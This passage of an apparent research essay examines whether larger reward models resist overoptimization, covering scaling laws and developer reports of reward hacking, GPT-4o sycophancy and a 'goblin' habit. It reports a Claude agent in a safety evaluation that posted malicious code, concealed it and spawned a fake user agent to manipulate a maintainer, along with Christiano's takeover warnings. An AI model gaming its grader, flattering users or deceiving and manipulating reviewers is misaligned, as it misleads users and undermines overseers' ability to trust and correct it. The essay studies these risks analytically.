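Here A₀ and B₀ are the starting values. For example, if B starts at four times A and doubles each generation while A triples, the formula gives 3.4 generations. In multiples of A₀, A is 27 and B is 32 after three generations, but A is 81 and B is 64 after four, so three successful generations would not show that the fourth will also succeed.

According to Gleave and colleagues, whether scale closes the gap between capability and robustness depends on the slopes of their scaling laws. The gap widens if robustness improves more slowly than capability, stays constant if the two improve at the same rate, and closes if robustness improves faster. In 2023 they knew of no quantitative scaling laws for robustness. Howe and colleagues later measured some. They found that attackers gained an advantage when both sides used more compute at a fixed model size, but that attacks on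 larger models took more compute.

For judges, much depends on whether β, the coefficient in Gao and colleagues' law that governs the decline in quality, keeps falling as judges grow. With α = 1, their reinforcement learning formula gives these turning points:

| β | Turning point |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 nats |
| 0.4 | 20 nats |
| 0.3 | 106 nats |
| 0.2 | about 3,000 nats |

If every tenfold increase in the judge's size lowered β by 0.1, B would grow faster with each increase, and the optimists' condition would probably hold by a wide margin. If β levelled off at 0.3, the turning point would never pass 106 nats, however large the judge became. These values of α and β are illustrative, and measurements of the trend stop at judges with 3 billion parameters.

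To settle the matter at frontier scale, developers would need to measure:

- the KL divergence at which independent human ratings peak, for judges of at least three sizes
- how far released policies have moved, in the same units and under the same training method
- how the peak changes when the policy grows and the judge does not
- how often the judge makes the same mistakes as the people or models that check it
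- how many new labels each update of the judge requires, and how long the updated judge lasts before the policy finds another error

Human ratings are necessary because a gold model may share the judge's errors.

### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek and OpenAI have published accounts of three cases in which rewards led to unwanted behavior in released models or in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several models kept mentioning goblins and similar creatures.

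| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o update | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge relative to policy | Same architecture | Not stated | Not stated |
| Updates to the judge during training | None described | Not stated | Not stated |
| Problem reported | Reward hacking with more steps | Flattery and excessive agreement | Frequent mentions of creatures |
| Developer's response | Used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps | Withdrew the update and added tests for sycophancy | Removed the reward and filtered training data |

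DeepSeek gave the most detail about its judge. Its helpfulness reward model had the same architecture as the policy, plus an output for the score, and was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset to discourage a bias toward length.

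DeepSeek could not train for as long as it wanted, even with a judge as large as the policy. The final stage raised the model's score on Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3, but a GPT-4 model graded that benchmark, and DeepSeek-V3 had used the benchmark's own prompt format to label the reward model's training data. Some of the gain may therefore reflect preferences common to the judge and the benchmark. The score on IFEval, where a program can check whether the model followed the instructions, rose from 78.1 to 83.3, so at least part of the improvement was probably real. The final stage also included rule-based rewards, so it is hard to tell how much of either gain came from the judge.

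In the GPT-4o case, the misleading signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had added as a reward. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

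The case complicates using human ratings as a gold reference, because users' quick reactions can favor agreeable responses. A study of overoptimization would therefore need ratings from people with the time and expertise to judge the content. The case also shows that a strong primary judge can lose its effect when a developer adds a weaker signal to the total reward.

The goblins came from a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score responses higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses without the personality, partly because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training examples.

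OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, when uses of "goblin" had risen by 175%. It traced the cause only after GPT-5.4, too late to protect GPT-5.5, which was already in training. Correcting a reward protects less when developers take longer to find the error than to start training the next model. The goblins did little harm, so they may have attracted less urgent attention than a dangerous habit would have.

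Neither OpenAI post gives the size of the judge, the KL divergence of the policy or a curve of human ratings during training. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a stronger judge would have prevented either problem, or how close other runs came to the point where human ratings start to fall.

### Leike, Hubinger and Christiano

In January 2026, Leike published the most detailed recent case for optimism in *Alignment is not solved*. He wrote that the behavior of early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning had made him nervous, but that developers had since shown they could manage it while increasing that training. Anthropic's models had become much better aligned between May and November 2025, and simple changes to the training data had reduced one kind of misbehavior by agents to almost zero.

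Leike's claim is about alignment in general, not about whether larger judges resist overoptimization. His main measure also depends on a judge, since one model tries to draw misbehavior out of the model under test and another grades the result. Those grades can become less reliable even if Anthropic doesn't train on them directly because, as Gleave and colleagues noted, developers optimize somewhat for any test they use to decide what to change in training. Leike called the measure very imperfect but said that other tests and users' impressions agreed with it.

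He also wrote that people can still read and understand what today's models produce. He expected that once they cannot, training will feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 working on hard tasks without clear answers but made little progress. Its best guess was that the tasks it had labels for did not benefit from reasoning. If so, reasoning judges would be of limited value on the tasks where developers most need a learned judge.

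One reader replied that correlated errors are a problem for Leike's plan to automate alignment research. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If closely related models do the research and check it, a subtle error could pass through every stage.

Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, shares much of Leike's view of the present. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most current language models pretty well aligned but said he remained very worried about future ones. He and Leike differ mainly over how far today's success will extend.

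Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, was more alarmed by November 2026. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he based the warning on the argument that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

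Christiano's main example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code, hid what it had done, and created a second agent that posed as a user to persuade the human maintainer to accept the code. The agent manipulated a human reviewer to complete a task, but the example does not show that training against a learned judge caused this behavior. Other writers also describe reward hacking as worsening. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that it has become more sophisticated with scale, though the paper mainly discusses training with checkable rewards. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) covers the goblins and earlier evidence from METR, an independent evaluator.

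In a podcast interview two days after Field's report, Christiano discussed how developers might control a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of success with superintelligence. That view resembles the worked example above, in which A overtakes B only after several successful generations.

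A method from OpenAI's alignment researchers could test part of Christiano's warning. They train a model on invented documents stating that its graders reward one way of writing a Python loop, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers a different one. The model cannot satisfy both, so its code shows which it favors. Repeating the test at several points in a training run would show whether the model increasingly favors its grader as optimization continues.
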